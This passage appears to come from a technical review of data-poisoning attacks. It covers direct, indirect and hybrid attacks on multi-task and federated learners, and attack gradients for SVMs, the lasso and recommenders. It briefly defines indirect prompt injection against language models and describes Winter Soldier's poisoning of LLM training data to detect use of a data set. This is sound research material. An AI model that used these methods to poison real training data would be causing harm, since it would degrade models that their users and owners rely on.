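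Zhao and colleagues call this learner's problem "highly non-linear and non-convex", which seems to be a mistake. Zhang and Yeung prove that it is jointly convex in the weights and Ω when the loss is squared error, and their argument carries over to any convex loss. Injected points only add convex terms once the attacker has fixed their values. The non-convexity arises because the attacker also varies the data. When λ₁ is above zero, the learner has a unique best W, so it does not matter whether the attacker is optimistic or pessimistic about ties.

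### The attacker's two sets of tasks

Zhao and colleagues give the attacker two sets of tasks. The target tasks, T, are the ones whose performance it wants to reduce, and the attacking tasks, A, are the ones into which it can inject data. Let Pᵢ be the data injected into task i and pᵢ the number of points in it, which is zero for any task outside A. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise Σ ℓ(Dₜ, wₜ*) over the tasks t in T, by choosing the permitted Pₛ for the tasks s in A,

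subject to: W* and Ω* minimise Σᵢ (1/(nᵢ + pᵢ)) ℓ(Dᵢ ∪ Pᵢ, wᵢ) + (λ₁/2) tr(WW′) + (λ₂/2) tr(WΩ⁻¹W′), with the same constraints on Ω.

This is the general bilevel program from earlier, with a multi-task learner at the lower level. It measures harm by the loss on the target tasks' clean training data, so it has the same bias towards the clean fit as other attacks on training loss. The upper level does not divide the loss by the number of examples, so a target task with ten times as much data counts roughly ten times as much. T appears only in the upper level. A determines which data the attacker may choose, and so which tasks have injected data at the lower level.

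The three types of attack are relations between these two sets.

In a direct attack, T = A. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an online shop where each task is to classify the reviews of one product as positive or negative. An attacker who wants the classifier to fail on certain products can write reviews of those same products.

In an indirect attack, T and A have no members in common. For example, a recommendation service might treat each user as a task and train a personal model on that user's feedback. An attacker usually cannot alter other people's feedback, but it can open fake accounts and submit feedback from them. The fake accounts are the attacking tasks, and the real users are the targets.

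In a hybrid attack, which combines the two, the attacker can inject data into target tasks and also into other tasks. This is the sensible reading of the definition by Zhao and colleagues, in which the attacker can inject data into "both target tasks and attacking tasks". Taken literally, that wording doesn't distinguish hybrid attacks from the other two kinds, because the attacking tasks are by definition the ones where the attacker can inject data.

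The rest of the program is the same for all three types of attack, so a single solver can handle them all. Zhao and colleagues wrote such a solver, called PATOM.

### The same attack on two small tasks

An extension of the two-task example shows the difference. Each task has one clean point, (1, 1), and the attacker's only target is task 1. The example omits the λ₁ term and keeps Ω and λ₂ at the values given above. The attacker injects one copy of (1, −1) into each task it can access.

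| Tasks with an injected point | Type | w₁ | w₂ | Clean loss on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No attack | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| 2 | Indirect | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.218 |
| 1 | Direct | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.751 |
| 1 and 2 | Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The indirect attack roughly doubles the loss on task 1 without changing that task's data. The injected point lowers w₂, and the third term then penalises a high w₁ more heavily. If the correlation is zero, w₁ is 0.571 whatever happens in task 2, so the indirect attack has no effect.

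Ω has to stay fixed in this example because the tasks have only one feature. Their weights therefore always lie on one line, so sin θ is zero and a learner that re-estimated Ω would treat the tasks separately. A learned Ω can link the tasks only if they have at least two features. Learning Ω also gives the attacker a second way to affect the target, since injected data can change the estimated relationships as well as the weights.

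An indirect attack is impossible when the learner has only one task, because that task must be the target and there is no other task to attack. The question therefore did not come up in the single-task work described earlier. Zhang and Yeung note that with a single task Ω is just a number and their model becomes ordinary regularised learning. If the learner has several tasks but fits each one separately, an attack can meet the definition of indirect but cannot harm the target, because the target's weights do not depend on the other tasks' data.

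### Tasks on separate devices

So far, one learner has held all the data. In federated learning, the data stay on the devices that produced them, and the devices exchange only what they need to train. In *Federated Multi-Task Learning*, Smith, Chiang and colleagues (2017) treat each device as a task and fit a separate model for each. Their running example is a network of mobile phones that learn to recognise what their owners are doing. People use their phones in different but overlapping ways, so it makes sense to fit separate models and link them.

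The alternating method updates the weights and Ω in turn. Updating the weights requires the data, but each device can update its own model's weights locally. Updating Ω requires only the weights, so a central server can do it without seeing any data. Each device's model influences the others through Ω, so an attacker with access to one device can affect the rest.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2020) puts this learner at the lower level of the same bilevel program. It calls the tasks "nodes" and the attacking tasks "source attacking nodes", and it computes the attack with its own algorithm, AT²FL, designed for data spread over many devices. In a direct attack, the attacker feeds counterfeit sensor readings into the target phones. In an indirect attack, the attacker feeds them into other phones and relies on communication between devices to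 affect the targets. The hybrid attack again combines the two.

Unlike the centralised model, the model of Sun and colleagues does not invert Ω. It uses the term λ₁ tr(WΩW′), following Smith and colleagues. A positive entry in Ω therefore increases the penalty on similar weights, which is the opposite of its effect in Zhang and Yeung's model, so the entries of the two matrices are not comparable. The program as Sun and colleagues print it needs two corrections. It trains each node on the intersection of its clean and injected data, which should be the union, as in a later equation. It also puts no constraint on Ω, so the learner could make λ₁ tr(WΩW′) arbitrarily negative.

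Whether an attack is direct, indirect or hybrid also depends on what counts as a task. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that there are options between one model for everybody and one model per device, and that a task may be a group of devices. If twenty phones share a model, an attacker who controls one of them has direct access to the task they all share. If each phone is its own task, the same attacker has direct access to one target at most and can reach the others only indirectly.

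The most common kind of federated learning trains a single model for all the devices. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) applies the three definitions there too, according to whether the attacker has access to the target devices. It describes how an attacker without access can train its own device on bad data, which damages the shared model that the targets then receive. This setting has no Ω and only one model, so under Zhao and colleagues' definitions there would be a single task and the attack would not be indirect. Both uses are reasonable, but the survey classifies attacks by device, while Zhao and colleagues classify them by task. The survey adds that the vast majority of published attacks assume access to the targets and are therefore direct.

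### Cases that do not fit neatly

Two sets can also be neither equal nor disjoint. The table covers all the possibilities for a learner with four tasks when the attacker wants to harm tasks 1 and 2.

| Attacking tasks | Relation to the targets | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Equal | Direct |
| 3, 4 | Disjoint | Indirect |
| 1, 2, 3 | All the targets and another task | Hybrid |
| 2, 3 | One target and another task | Hybrid |
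| 1 | One target and no other task | None, strictly |

The sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3} both give hybrid attacks, but an attacker with {1, 2, 3} can do everything a direct attacker can, while one with {2, 3} can reach task 1 only through the relationships between tasks. An attacker with {1} has less access than a direct attacker and no access to non-target tasks, so it fits none of the definitions. This could be called a hybrid attack because it is direct for task 1 and indirect for task 2, but "hybrid" would then mean little more than "neither direct nor indirect".

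Zhao and colleagues use the term "hybrid attack" loosely in their experiments. In one, they take the first three of the robot arm's seven tasks as targets and compute three attacks they call hybrid, using tasks 2 to 5, 3 to 6 and 4 to 7 as the attacking tasks. The last set contains no target, so that attack is indirect by their own definition. In a similar experiment on landmine detection, the targets are tasks 1 to 15, and one of the hybrid attacks has access to tasks 15 to 29, which include only one target, task 15.

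It would be more informative to report the share of the target tasks that the attacker can reach and the number of other tasks it can reach. In a direct attack, the share is one and the attacker can reach no other tasks, while in an indirect attack the share is zero. All other attacks could still be called hybrid, but readers could tell from the two numbers which kind of hybrid each one is.

The program takes the list of tasks as given, whereas an attacker who opens fake accounts adds tasks to it. The modeller can include these accounts from the start as tasks with no clean data. But the attacker then controls the number of tasks, and a budget stated as a share of each task's clean data no longer makes sense for the fake accounts.

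### Whether a hybrid attack is always at least as harmful

One might expect the best hybrid attack to do at least as much damage as the best direct one, since more access seems to allow more harm. This conclusion follows from four premises.

Premise 1: Both attackers face the same learner and clean data, have the same target tasks, and measure harm in the same way.

Premise 2: The hybrid attacker can inject data into every target task, as well as into at least one other task.

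Premise 3 is that the hybrid attacker can make any choice in each target task that the direct attacker can, and may leave its budget for the other tasks unused.

A preliminary conclusion is that the hybrid attacker can reproduce any direct attack by injecting the same points and leaving the other tasks alone. The learner then solves the same problem and arrives at the same weights, so the harm is the same.

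Premise 4: Each attacker finds its globally optimal solution.

The best hybrid attack is at least as harmful as the best direct attack, because the options available to a hybrid attacker include every direct attack.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that the attack with more access is at least as harmful as the other. If the tasks are unrelated, the extra access adds no harm and the two attacks are equally harmful. The argument also applies to the harm U that the attacker maximises, not to test error.

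Premise 2 is false in many experiments. For a hybrid attack, Sun and colleagues choose attacking nodes at random from all the nodes, taking as many as there are targets. These nodes can include every target only if they are exactly the targets, which makes the attack direct. For their data from six clinics, with three as targets, there are 20 possible sets of attacking nodes. One is the target set, one contains no targets, and the other 18 contain one or two. Their direct attacks did more damage than their hybrid ones, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because the hybrid attackers usually could not reach all the targets.

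Premise 3 fails if the attacker must spread a fixed total budget evenly across the tasks. In the two-task example, suppose the attacker has two points with labels fixed at −1 and features between −1 and 1. A direct attack that puts two copies of (1, −1) into task 1 gives a clean loss of 1.091. An attacker who must put one point into each task can raise the clean loss to at most 1.000, since no permitted pair of points makes w₁ negative. An attacker who could choose the split could put both points into task 1, and so would do at least as well as the direct attacker.

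Both papers set the number of injected points in each attacking task to a fixed share of its clean data. The attacker must inject that full share into every attacking task, so adding a task increases the total number of injected points. If a hybrid attack does more harm, the reason may be this larger total rather than access to more tasks. A comparison that isolates the effect of access would hold the total constant and let the attacker choose how to divide it among the tasks.

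Premise 4 is the least realistic, because the usual algorithms find only local maxima. A hybrid attacker searches over more variables and may stop at a less harmful attack than the direct attacker found. The hybrid attacker can easily avoid this by starting from the best known direct attack and accepting a change only if it increases the harm. The result is then at least as harmful as that direct attack, even if neither is globally optimal.

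The same reasoning shows that a hybrid attacker does at least as well as an indirect attacker if it can use all the same attacking tasks. It does not show whether direct or indirect attacks are stronger, because neither attacker can do everything the other can. Zhao and colleagues found direct attacks more effective at the same budget, but they point out that an indirect attacker may have a much larger budget because it can supply any amount of data through accounts it has created.

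However, the size of the budget may matter less than this suggests, because the learner averages the loss within each task. In the two-task example, unlimited copies of (1, −1) in task 2 raise the clean loss on task 1 only to 0.36, whereas one copy in task 1 raises it to 0.751. Averaging does not limit the effect of opening more accounts in the same way, because each account adds its own term to the learner's objective.

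### Other meanings of "targeted" and "indirect"

An attack can have target tasks without being targeted in the usual sense. Targeted and indiscriminate (or untargeted) attacks correspond roughly to the integrity and availability attacks described earlier, and Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues treat that distinction as separate from the attacker's access to the targets. The attacks of Zhao and colleagues target particular tasks but are indiscriminate within them, since they raise the loss on all of a target task's examples. An attacker with fake accounts could instead try to make one user's model recommend one product, which would be an indirect and targeted attack. If every task is a target, an indirect attack is impossible because there is no other task to attack from.

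In indirect prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document, and a language model follows them when it reads the text on a user's behalf. The attack is indirect because the instructions arrive through third-party material instead of the user's prompt. It does not involve tasks that share a learner. In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues list it separately from data poisoning and only among attacks on generative systems. The model is not retrained, so there is no learner's problem at the lower level.

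"Indirect data poisoning" is closer, because it changes training data, but "indirect" here describes the content of the injected examples. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for poisoning that teaches a language model a behaviour that never appears in its training data. The method is meant to help the owner of a data set find out whether somebody has trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens (the units of text that the model processes), and puts neither into the data. Instead, the owner searches for other texts that push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction during training as the secret pair would.

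If the finished model ranks the secret response's tokens among its most likely continuations of the secret prompt, it has probably trained on the data. The test is strong because a model that had not trained on the data would seldom do this. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, the chance that a given random token is among the model's top 20 predictions is about 0.04 per cent. In experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Bouaziz and colleagues needed fewer than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens to implant a detectable secret, and found no significant loss of performance on standard benchmarks. In the terms of Zhao and colleagues, this is a direct attack, because the altered texts go into the training data of the model that is meant to learn the secret.

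## Computing the attack gradient from the learner's optimality conditions

Whichever tasks an attacker can reach, it has to decide which way to move the points it controls. If the learner's problem has an exact solution, its optimality conditions give this direction from a single trained model. Finding it by trial would mean changing one feature of one point slightly, retraining the learner, checking whether the harm has increased, and repeating this for every feature. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so each small step would take 784 training runs. The derivation from the optimality conditions is simplest for one task, and linked tasks follow the same steps with more equations.

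### Differentiating the learner's solution

Suppose the attacker controls one number x, and the learner has one weight, a smooth objective and no constraints. Write L(x, w) for the learner's objective when the injected point has feature x. At the learner's solution w*, the slope of L in w is zero:

∂L/∂w = 0 at w = w*(x).

The learner retrains whenever x changes, so this equation holds for every x. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as x moves, and its derivative with respect to x is zero too. Since x affects the slope both directly and by changing w*, that derivative has two terms:

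∂²L/∂w∂x + H · dw*/dx = 0, where H = ∂²L/∂w².

The first term is the change in slope at the old weight when the injected point moves. The second is the change in slope as the weight moves, and the learner moves the weight just far enough for the two to cancel. Solving for the learner's response gives

dw*/dx = −H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂w∂x.

This method is implicit differentiation. It gives the derivative of w* without needing a formula for w* itself. The chain rule then turns the learner's response into the attack gradient:

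dU/dx = (dU/dw) · dw*/dx = −(dU/dw) H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂w∂x.

If the model has several weights, H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to w, and the formula is otherwise the same. If the attacker's objective also depends directly on the injected points, as the detection risk R does in the stealthy attacks on regression, the attacker adds the objective's direct derivative with respect to those points to the gradient.

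In the one-weight example, L = (w − 1)² + (xw + 1)² + w², so H = 4 + 2x² and the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂w∂x is 4xw + 2. At x = 0 the learner chooses w* = 1/2, where H is 4 and the mixed derivative is 2, so dw*/dx = −1/2. The clean loss U = (w − 1)² has slope −1 at w = 1/2, so at x = 0 it rises at a rate of 1/2 as x increases.

This example also has a closed form, w* = (1 − x)/(2 + x²), which we can use as a check. Its derivative is (x² − 2x − 2)/(2 + x²)², which is −2/4 = −1/2 at x = 0, as before. The table repeats the calculation at other values of x.

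| x | H | Mixed derivative | dw*/dx | Attack gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 5.62 | −0.434 | 0.077 | −0.050 |
| −0.732 | 5.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.444 | −0.543 | 0.845 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | −0.333 | 0.667 |

The gradient is negative at x = −0.9, so the ascent moves left to the harmless local maximum at x = −1. At x = 1 the gradient is still positive, and the attack stops there only because of the limit on x.

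### When the derivative exists

The implicit function theorem justifies this calculation if ∂L/∂w has continuous derivatives in both x and w near the solution and H is invertible there. Then, for every x close to the starting value, the equation ∂L/∂w = 0 has exactly one solution near the old w*, and that solution changes smoothly with x.

A regularised convex learner with a smooth loss always meets the second requirement, because its objective is strongly convex. Without the penalty, H may not be invertible. In the earlier example where the second feature was 0 in every training point, H has a row of zeros, so the equation does not determine how the second weight responds. H is also not invertible for Salas's follower, whose reply jumps as x passes zero, because the second derivative is zero.

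The theorem covers solutions of ∂L/∂w = 0, which may not be global minima of the learner's objective. If the objective is convex, every such solution is a global minimum. A non-convex objective can have several minima, and the derivative then describes only how the nearest one moves. It doesn't show whether another minimum is about to become better.

Even where the attack gradient exists, it can be zero at the attacker's starting point. Without its penalty, the one-weight learner fits the clean point perfectly at x = 0, with w* = 1. The weight now responds twice as strongly to x as before, with dw*/dx = −1, but the attack gradient is zero because the clean loss has zero slope at its minimum. An attacker who measures harm by the clean training loss of an unregularised learner therefore has to start from a point that already changes the fitted model.

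### Solving one system instead of thousands

Suppose the learner has d weights and the attacker controls m numbers, such as every feature of every injected point. The matrix of mixed derivatives, M, then has d rows and m columns. Let g be the column vector of derivatives of U with respect to the weights. The attack gradient is −gᵀH⁻¹M. There are two ways to compute it.

The obvious method starts from the right. It solves a linear system in H for each of the m columns of M to get the Jacobian dw*/dx, which contains the derivative of every weight with respect to every number the attacker controls. Multiplying the Jacobian by g then gives the gradient. The adjoint method starts from the left, solving the single system Hv = g for the vector v and then computing −Mᵀv. Both methods give the same gradient because matrix multiplication is associative and H is symmetric.

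The adjoint method saves nothing if the attacker controls only one number, but the saving can be very large when m is large. With 1,000 weights and 100 injected points of 1,000 features each, m is 100,000. Both methods first factorise H, which takes about 170 million multiplications, and each system then takes about a million more to solve. The full Jacobian requires 100,000 of these solutions, or about 100 billion multiplications, and has 100 million entries to store. The adjoint method requires only one solution and a product with M, which takes at most 100 million multiplications.

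For linear regression, the attacker does not need to build M. If the loss on the injected point is e²/2, where e = w·x − y is the error, the part of the attack gradient for this point is −[(x·v)w + ev]. Computing this takes a few thousand multiplications per point instead of a million.

Alesiani (2023), in *Implicit Bilevel Optimization*, uses the same ordering to train neural networks that contain a whole bilevel program as a layer. Training the rest of the network requires knowing how the solutions of both levels change with the layer's input. Alesiani differentiates the two levels' optimality conditions together and multiplies from left to right, so the backward pass needs only linear algebra and does not solve the bilevel program again. The adjoint method still requires solving one system in H, and for a network with millions of weights even that calls for approximate inverses.

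### Learners with constraints

If the learner's weights have to satisfy constraints, the slope of L need not be zero at the solution. The KKT conditions take the place of the single equation. For example, suppose the one-weight learner may not choose a weight above 0.4. Its solution satisfies

∂L/∂w + μ = 0, w ≤ 0.4, μ ≥ 0 and μ(w − 0.4) = 0,

where the multiplier μ measures how hard the limit holds the weight back. The last condition makes μ zero unless the weight is at its limit.

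At x = 0, the learner would choose w = 0.5 without the limit, but the limit holds it at w = 0.4, with μ = 0.4. Because μ is positive, a small change in x leaves the weight at the limit. The attacker can therefore treat w = 0.4 as an equation and differentiate it along with the first condition. This gives dw*/dx = 0 and dμ/dx = −2, so only the multiplier changes and the attack gradient is zero.

The multiplier falls to zero at x ≈ 0.186. Beyond that point the learner's optimal weight is below 0.4 and the limit no longer binds, so dw*/dx jumps from 0 to about −0.56. The derivative does not exist at the changeover because the slopes on either side differ. Gradient ascent would not move from any starting point below 0.186, a range that covers 59 per cent of the permitted interval, even though the clean loss is 0.36 there and rises to 1 at x = 1.

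In general, the attacker keeps the active constraints, which hold as equations with positive multipliers, and drops those that hold as strict inequalities. Differentiating the remaining optimality conditions gives a linear system for how the weights and active multipliers respond to a change in the attack. If the system is invertible, its solution is correct as long as the same constraints stay active.

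### Support vector machines

Biggio and colleagues used this procedure to attack support vector machines. A support vector machine gives an input z the score f(z) = Σⱼ αⱼyⱼK(xⱼ, z) + b and predicts the class from the score's sign. Here yⱼ is the label, 1 or −1, of training point xⱼ, and the kernel K measures the similarity of two points. In a linear classifier, K is the dot product. Training chooses b and the α values, each between 0 and a constant C that limits the influence of any one training point.

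The KKT conditions require Σⱼ yⱼαⱼ = 0 and sort the training points into three sets.

| Set | Score times label | Value of α |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | Above 1 | 0 |
| Margin support vectors | Exactly 1 | Between 0 and C |
| Error support vectors | Below 1 | C |

When the injected point moves very slightly, reserve points keep α = 0 and error support vectors keep α = C. Only b and the α values of the margin support vectors can respond, and they must do so in a way that keeps those points exactly on the margin. Let x_c be the injected point and y_c its label, and suppose it is an error support vector, as a mislabelled point often is. Write d for the rate of change as one feature of x_c moves. Then

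Σⱼ yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) dαⱼ + yᵢ db = −C yᵢy_c dK(xᵢ, x_c) for every margin support vector i,

Σⱼ yⱼ dαⱼ = 0,

where the sums run over the margin support vectors. The right-hand side is the disturbance from the injected point, and the left-hand side is the learner's compensation for it. The system has one unknown per margin support vector, plus one for b, so it can be small even when the data have many features. If the injected point is itself on the margin, its own equation has more terms, because its similarity to every other support vector changes.

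To illustrate the equations with a small example, let C = 1 and let the clean data be (1, 0) and (0, 0) with label 1, and (−1, 0) with label −1. The attacker injects (0, 0.5) with label −1. The trained classifier has weights 1 and −0.5 and b = 0. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are on the margin, each with α = 1/2, and the other two are error support vectors.

Suppose the attacker raises the injected point's second feature. Both margin points have 0 for that feature, so the disturbance is zero and neither b nor any α changes. But the injected point contributes directly to the second weight, which falls by the same amount as the feature rises. The score of a validation point (1, 1) with label 1 also falls by that amount, so its hinge loss, the shortfall of the score from 1, rises at a rate of 1.

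Moving the injected point to the right has no effect at first. The system gives dα = 1/2 for both margin points and db = 0, and the margin points' extra influence on the first weight exactly cancels that of the injected point. When the injected point's first feature reaches 1, both α values reach C and the two points leave the margin. They can no longer compensate, so the first weight then falls by one unit for each unit the injected point moves. The derivative to the left of 1 does not predict this change, because it holds only while the three sets keep the same members.

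Biggio and colleagues dealt with the restriction by taking many small steps of fixed size and updating the exact solution after each one. They decided against a line search, which would try longer steps, because updating the solution after a large move can take a great deal of computation. A second difficulty is that the ascent stops if the injected point becomes a reserve point, because its α is then zero and it has no influence on the classifier. They therefore started from a copy of a training point from the other class, with its label flipped. Such a point usually lies on the wrong side of the boundary for its new label, which makes it an error support vector with α = C.

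The method also works with non-linear kernels, since the injected point enters the equations only through K. Earlier attacks on such classifiers found a harmful position in the kernel's feature space, which is of little use to an attacker who has to supply an actual image or message.

The experiment on handwritten digits, in which one injected image raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent, used a linear classifier with C = 1. The digit pairs were 7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0. Each attack began with an image of the first digit labelled as the second and used 500 validation images to compute the gradient. The images gradually came to resemble their false labels. The foot of the 7 straightened towards a 1, and the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like an 8.

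Each run starts with a mislabelled image, so the runs also separate the effect of the false label from that of the gradient. The final errors were well above those from the false label alone. When Biggio and colleagues added more points one at a time, the error kept growing. It was generally higher on the validation images than on the test images. They attribute this to the smaller validation sample, but the same gap would be expected if the attack partly overfitted the validation images, which were used to compute it.

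### The lasso and other learners with kinks

The lasso is a regression method with the penalty λ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The absolute value has a kink at zero, which tends to make many weights exactly zero, so the lasso in effect selects a few features. The kink also means that L is not differentiable in w at solutions where some weights are zero.

If the one-weight learner's penalty is |w| instead of w², it still chooses w* = 1/2 at x = 0. The absolute value is linear on either side of zero, so it adds nothing to H. H is now 2, which gives dw*/dx = −1. As x rises, the weight falls to zero at x = 1/2 and stays there for all larger x. The derivative dw*/dx therefore jumps from −0.8 to 0 at x = 1/2.

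At w = 0, any number r between −1 and 1 can serve as the slope of |w| and is called a subgradient. The solution w = 0 is optimal if some choice of r makes the total slope zero, which here requires r = 2 − 2x. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, r falls from 1 to 0 while the weight stays at 0. Here r plays the same role as the multiplier μ in the constrained example.

*Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) uses this condition to attack the lasso, ridge regression (which has the squared penalty) and the elastic net (which mixes the two). The attacker maximises the learner's whole criterion on the clean data, including the penalty, so r appears directly in the attack gradient. The optimality condition determines r, which gives the attacker a single direction. Without it, r could take any value between −1 and 1 for each zero weight, and the attacker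 would have a huge number of possible directions to explore.

They then obtain the learner's response by solving one linear system. The system differs between methods only in what the penalty adds to H. The lasso adds nothing, ridge regression adds λ along the diagonal, and the elastic net adds a fraction of λ. As written, the system covers all the weights and treats r as constant, which is correct only for nonzero weights. In the one-weight example at x = 0.75, it gives a slope of −0.64, but the true slope is 0. The attacker can correct this by keeping only the rows and columns of the selected features and holding the other weights at zero.

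Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on PDF malware detection, using counts of 114 keywords as features and training sets of 300 files. Adding 75 poisoned examples, or 20 per cent of the final training set, raised the lasso's error from 2 to 20 per cent. The errors of ridge regression and the elastic net rose slightly less. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less harm. An attacker with a substitute training set from the same source did about as well as one with the real training set.

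The effect on feature selection appeared sooner. Xiao and colleagues compared each learner's most important features before and after the attack, using an index that is 1 if the two lists are identical and about 0 if they overlap only as much as expected by chance, which is about 8 features for lists of 30 out of 114. The lasso's index was close to zero with less than 5 per cent of the data poisoned. Ridge regression held up better, and they suggest this is because it spreads its weights over more features. The penalty stayed fixed during these attacks, so the figures may overstate the damage.

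Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, treat kinks and constraints together. Their learner minimises a smooth convex function plus a piecewise-linear function of smooth functions, which covers the lasso penalty, the hinge loss and ordinary inequality constraints. They prove that the learner's solution is unique and changes smoothly near a given x if three conditions hold there. Roughly, the constraints must be well behaved, the objective must curve upwards in the directions that matter, and no piece may be about to become active or inactive. Their formula for the derivative again contains an inverse, but only over the directions that the active pieces allow. For the lasso, these directions keep the zero weights at zero.

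The three conditions may not all hold at every step, so Solla and Royset replace each kink in the learner's problem with a small smooth curve and add a small squared penalty. The altered problem has exactly one solution for every x, even if the original has several or none. That solution still changes slope abruptly at some values of x, because the curvature jumps where each smooth curve meets the straight part. The algorithm therefore computes gradients at several random points near the current one, where the derivative exists with probability one, and combines them into a single direction. It shrinks the curves and the penalty as it runs.

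One of their tests is a poisoning attack on an elastic net with 50 features and 100 training examples. The attacker may change every label, but the squared changes may sum to at most 100, a limit they describe as about 3 per cent of the size of the labels. The attack raised the validation error from 8.48 to 16.8, while the best of 2,000 random attacks reached 11.3. The theory requires gradients at 101 points per step, but with only 5 the error was 17.0 and the running time fell from 34 seconds to 3. The error on separate test data was 13.4, so part of the damage was again specific to the validation set. The figures are averages over five synthetic data sets, and random search is a weak baseline with 100 labels to choose, so the result mainly shows that a gradient attack can work despite kinks.

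### Influence functions

The inverse of H also appears in the influence function, a much older technique from robust statistics that estimates how much a fitted model depends on each of its data points. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions to modern machine learning to trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it.

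Suppose the learner gives one example z a little extra weight ε in its objective. Let ℓ(z, w) be the loss on that example. Differentiating the optimality condition in ε instead of x gives

dw*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∂ℓ(z, w*)/∂w.

The chain rule then gives the change in the loss on any test example. The only difference from the attack calculation is that the gradient of one example's loss replaces the mixed derivative. The attack gradient comes from perturbing a training input instead of its weight, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes can also be done without retraining the model.

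*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) scores each training example by its effect on one particular prediction. A positive score means that, without the example, the model would probably be less confident in that prediction. A defender can use these scores to look for suspicious training data. Koh and Liang used influence functions to find errors in data sets and to create poisoned images that look the same as the originals.

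An attacker moves a point by a small step and retrains, so the derivative only has to be accurate over that step. Adding or removing a whole example is a larger change, and the estimate can be poor when there are few other examples. In the one-weight example, training on the clean point alone gives w* = 1/2. The influence function predicts that adding (1, −1) will change the weight to −0.25, but the true new weight is 0. With 100 copies of the clean point and a penalty 100 times as strong, the predicted and true weights are both 0.4925 to four decimal places.

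First-order influence estimates become unreliable again when an attacker adds many points at once. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a large group can change the parameters too much for a first-order estimate to be accurate. For linear models, adding a second-order term brought the estimates closer to the true effects. A poisoning budget of 20 per cent is a change of this size, so a single influence calculation on the clean model does not reliably predict the attack's effect.

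Neural networks pose a different problem for the method because their objectives are not convex and training rarely reaches an exact minimum. Koh and Liang accept that the theory no longer holds in this case, but report that the approximations still gave useful information about convolutional networks, a kind of network widely used for images. Goldblum and colleagues say that influence functions sped up bilevel attacks on classical models, but conclude from later work that these functions do not effectively capture how modern deep networks depend on their training data.

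## Attack gradients when several tasks are learned together

When a learner fits several tasks together, the exact attack gradient includes the effect of each injected point on every task's weights. Published attacks on linked tasks use a simpler formula that keeps some of the learner's variables fixed. In small examples, this formula can give the opposite of the direction in which the attacker should move a point.

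### Fake users in a recommendation system

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives an early version of the shortcut. Collaborative filtering uses other people's ratings to predict how a person would rate an item. The learner gives each user i a short vector uᵢ and each item j a vector qⱼ of the same length, and predicts the rating uᵢ·qⱼ. It chooses the vectors to minimise the squared error on the known ratings plus a penalty on large entries.

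The attacker adds fake users and chooses their ratings. The real users' ratings stay the same, but the fake ratings shift the item vectors, and every prediction depends on those. If each user is a task, this is much like an indirect attack. (Li and colleagues use the term "hybrid attack" too, but for an attacker who mixes availability and integrity goals.)

The learner's vectors satisfy two sets of optimality conditions, where rᵢⱼ is the rating that user i gave item j:

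λᵤuᵢ = Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − uᵢ·qⱼ)qⱼ, summed over the items that user i rated,

λ_q qⱼ = Σᵢ (rᵢⱼ − uᵢ·qⱼ)uᵢ, summed over the users who rated item j.

The first line is an ordinary regularised regression for one user when the item vectors are fixed, and the second is the same for one item when the user vectors are fixed. Alternating minimisation, a common training method, solves the two in turn.

Li and colleagues differentiate each condition separately with respect to a fake rating. They hold all the user vectors fixed when differentiating the item vector, and hold the item vectors fixed when differentiating the fake user's vector. They set the derivative of every real user's vector to zero, reasoning that the real ratings do not change. But a real user's vector also depends on the item vectors, which do change. Li and colleagues describe the result as approximate.

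A case with one item, one real user and one fake user illustrates the shortcut's error. Suppose each vector is a single number, both penalties are 1, the real user rates the item 3 and the fake user rates it 4. Training gives 1.2 for the real user, 1.6 for the fake user and 2 for the item, so the real user's predicted rating is 2.4. With the user numbers fixed, this prediction rises at a rate of 0.384 as the fake rating rises. The exact rate is 0.096, because the real user's number falls as the item's number rises, which offsets most of the effect. The shortcut gets the direction right here but makes the effect four times too large.

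Li and colleagues pick at random which items each fake user will rate, because optimising that choice as well would be much harder. They then move the ratings along an approximate gradient and clip any that leave the permitted range. A stealthier version uses the same gradient, but also pulls each rating towards the average that real users gave the item and adds random noise at every step.

The method extends to a learner that chooses the whole matrix of predicted ratings at once and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The problem is convex, but the penalty has a kink wherever a singular value is zero, as the lasso penalty has at zero weights. The optimality condition therefore contains a subgradient, which is held fixed during differentiation. The equations for a fake user's vector may have no solution or many, but adding a small squared penalty gives exactly one.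 The real users' vectors again have zero derivative.

*Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a problem with existing solutions to the bilevel attack on recommenders. It proposes an exact solution and verifies it on a synthetic data set. Because the exact solution takes a lot of time and computing resources, the paper also offers two approximations.

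### PATOM's formula

PATOM, the solver that Zhao and colleagues wrote for multi-task relationship learning, also holds some variables fixed when it differentiates the optimality conditions. It first fixes the task relationship matrix Ω, which removes the constraints on Ω and leaves a regression problem in only the weights.

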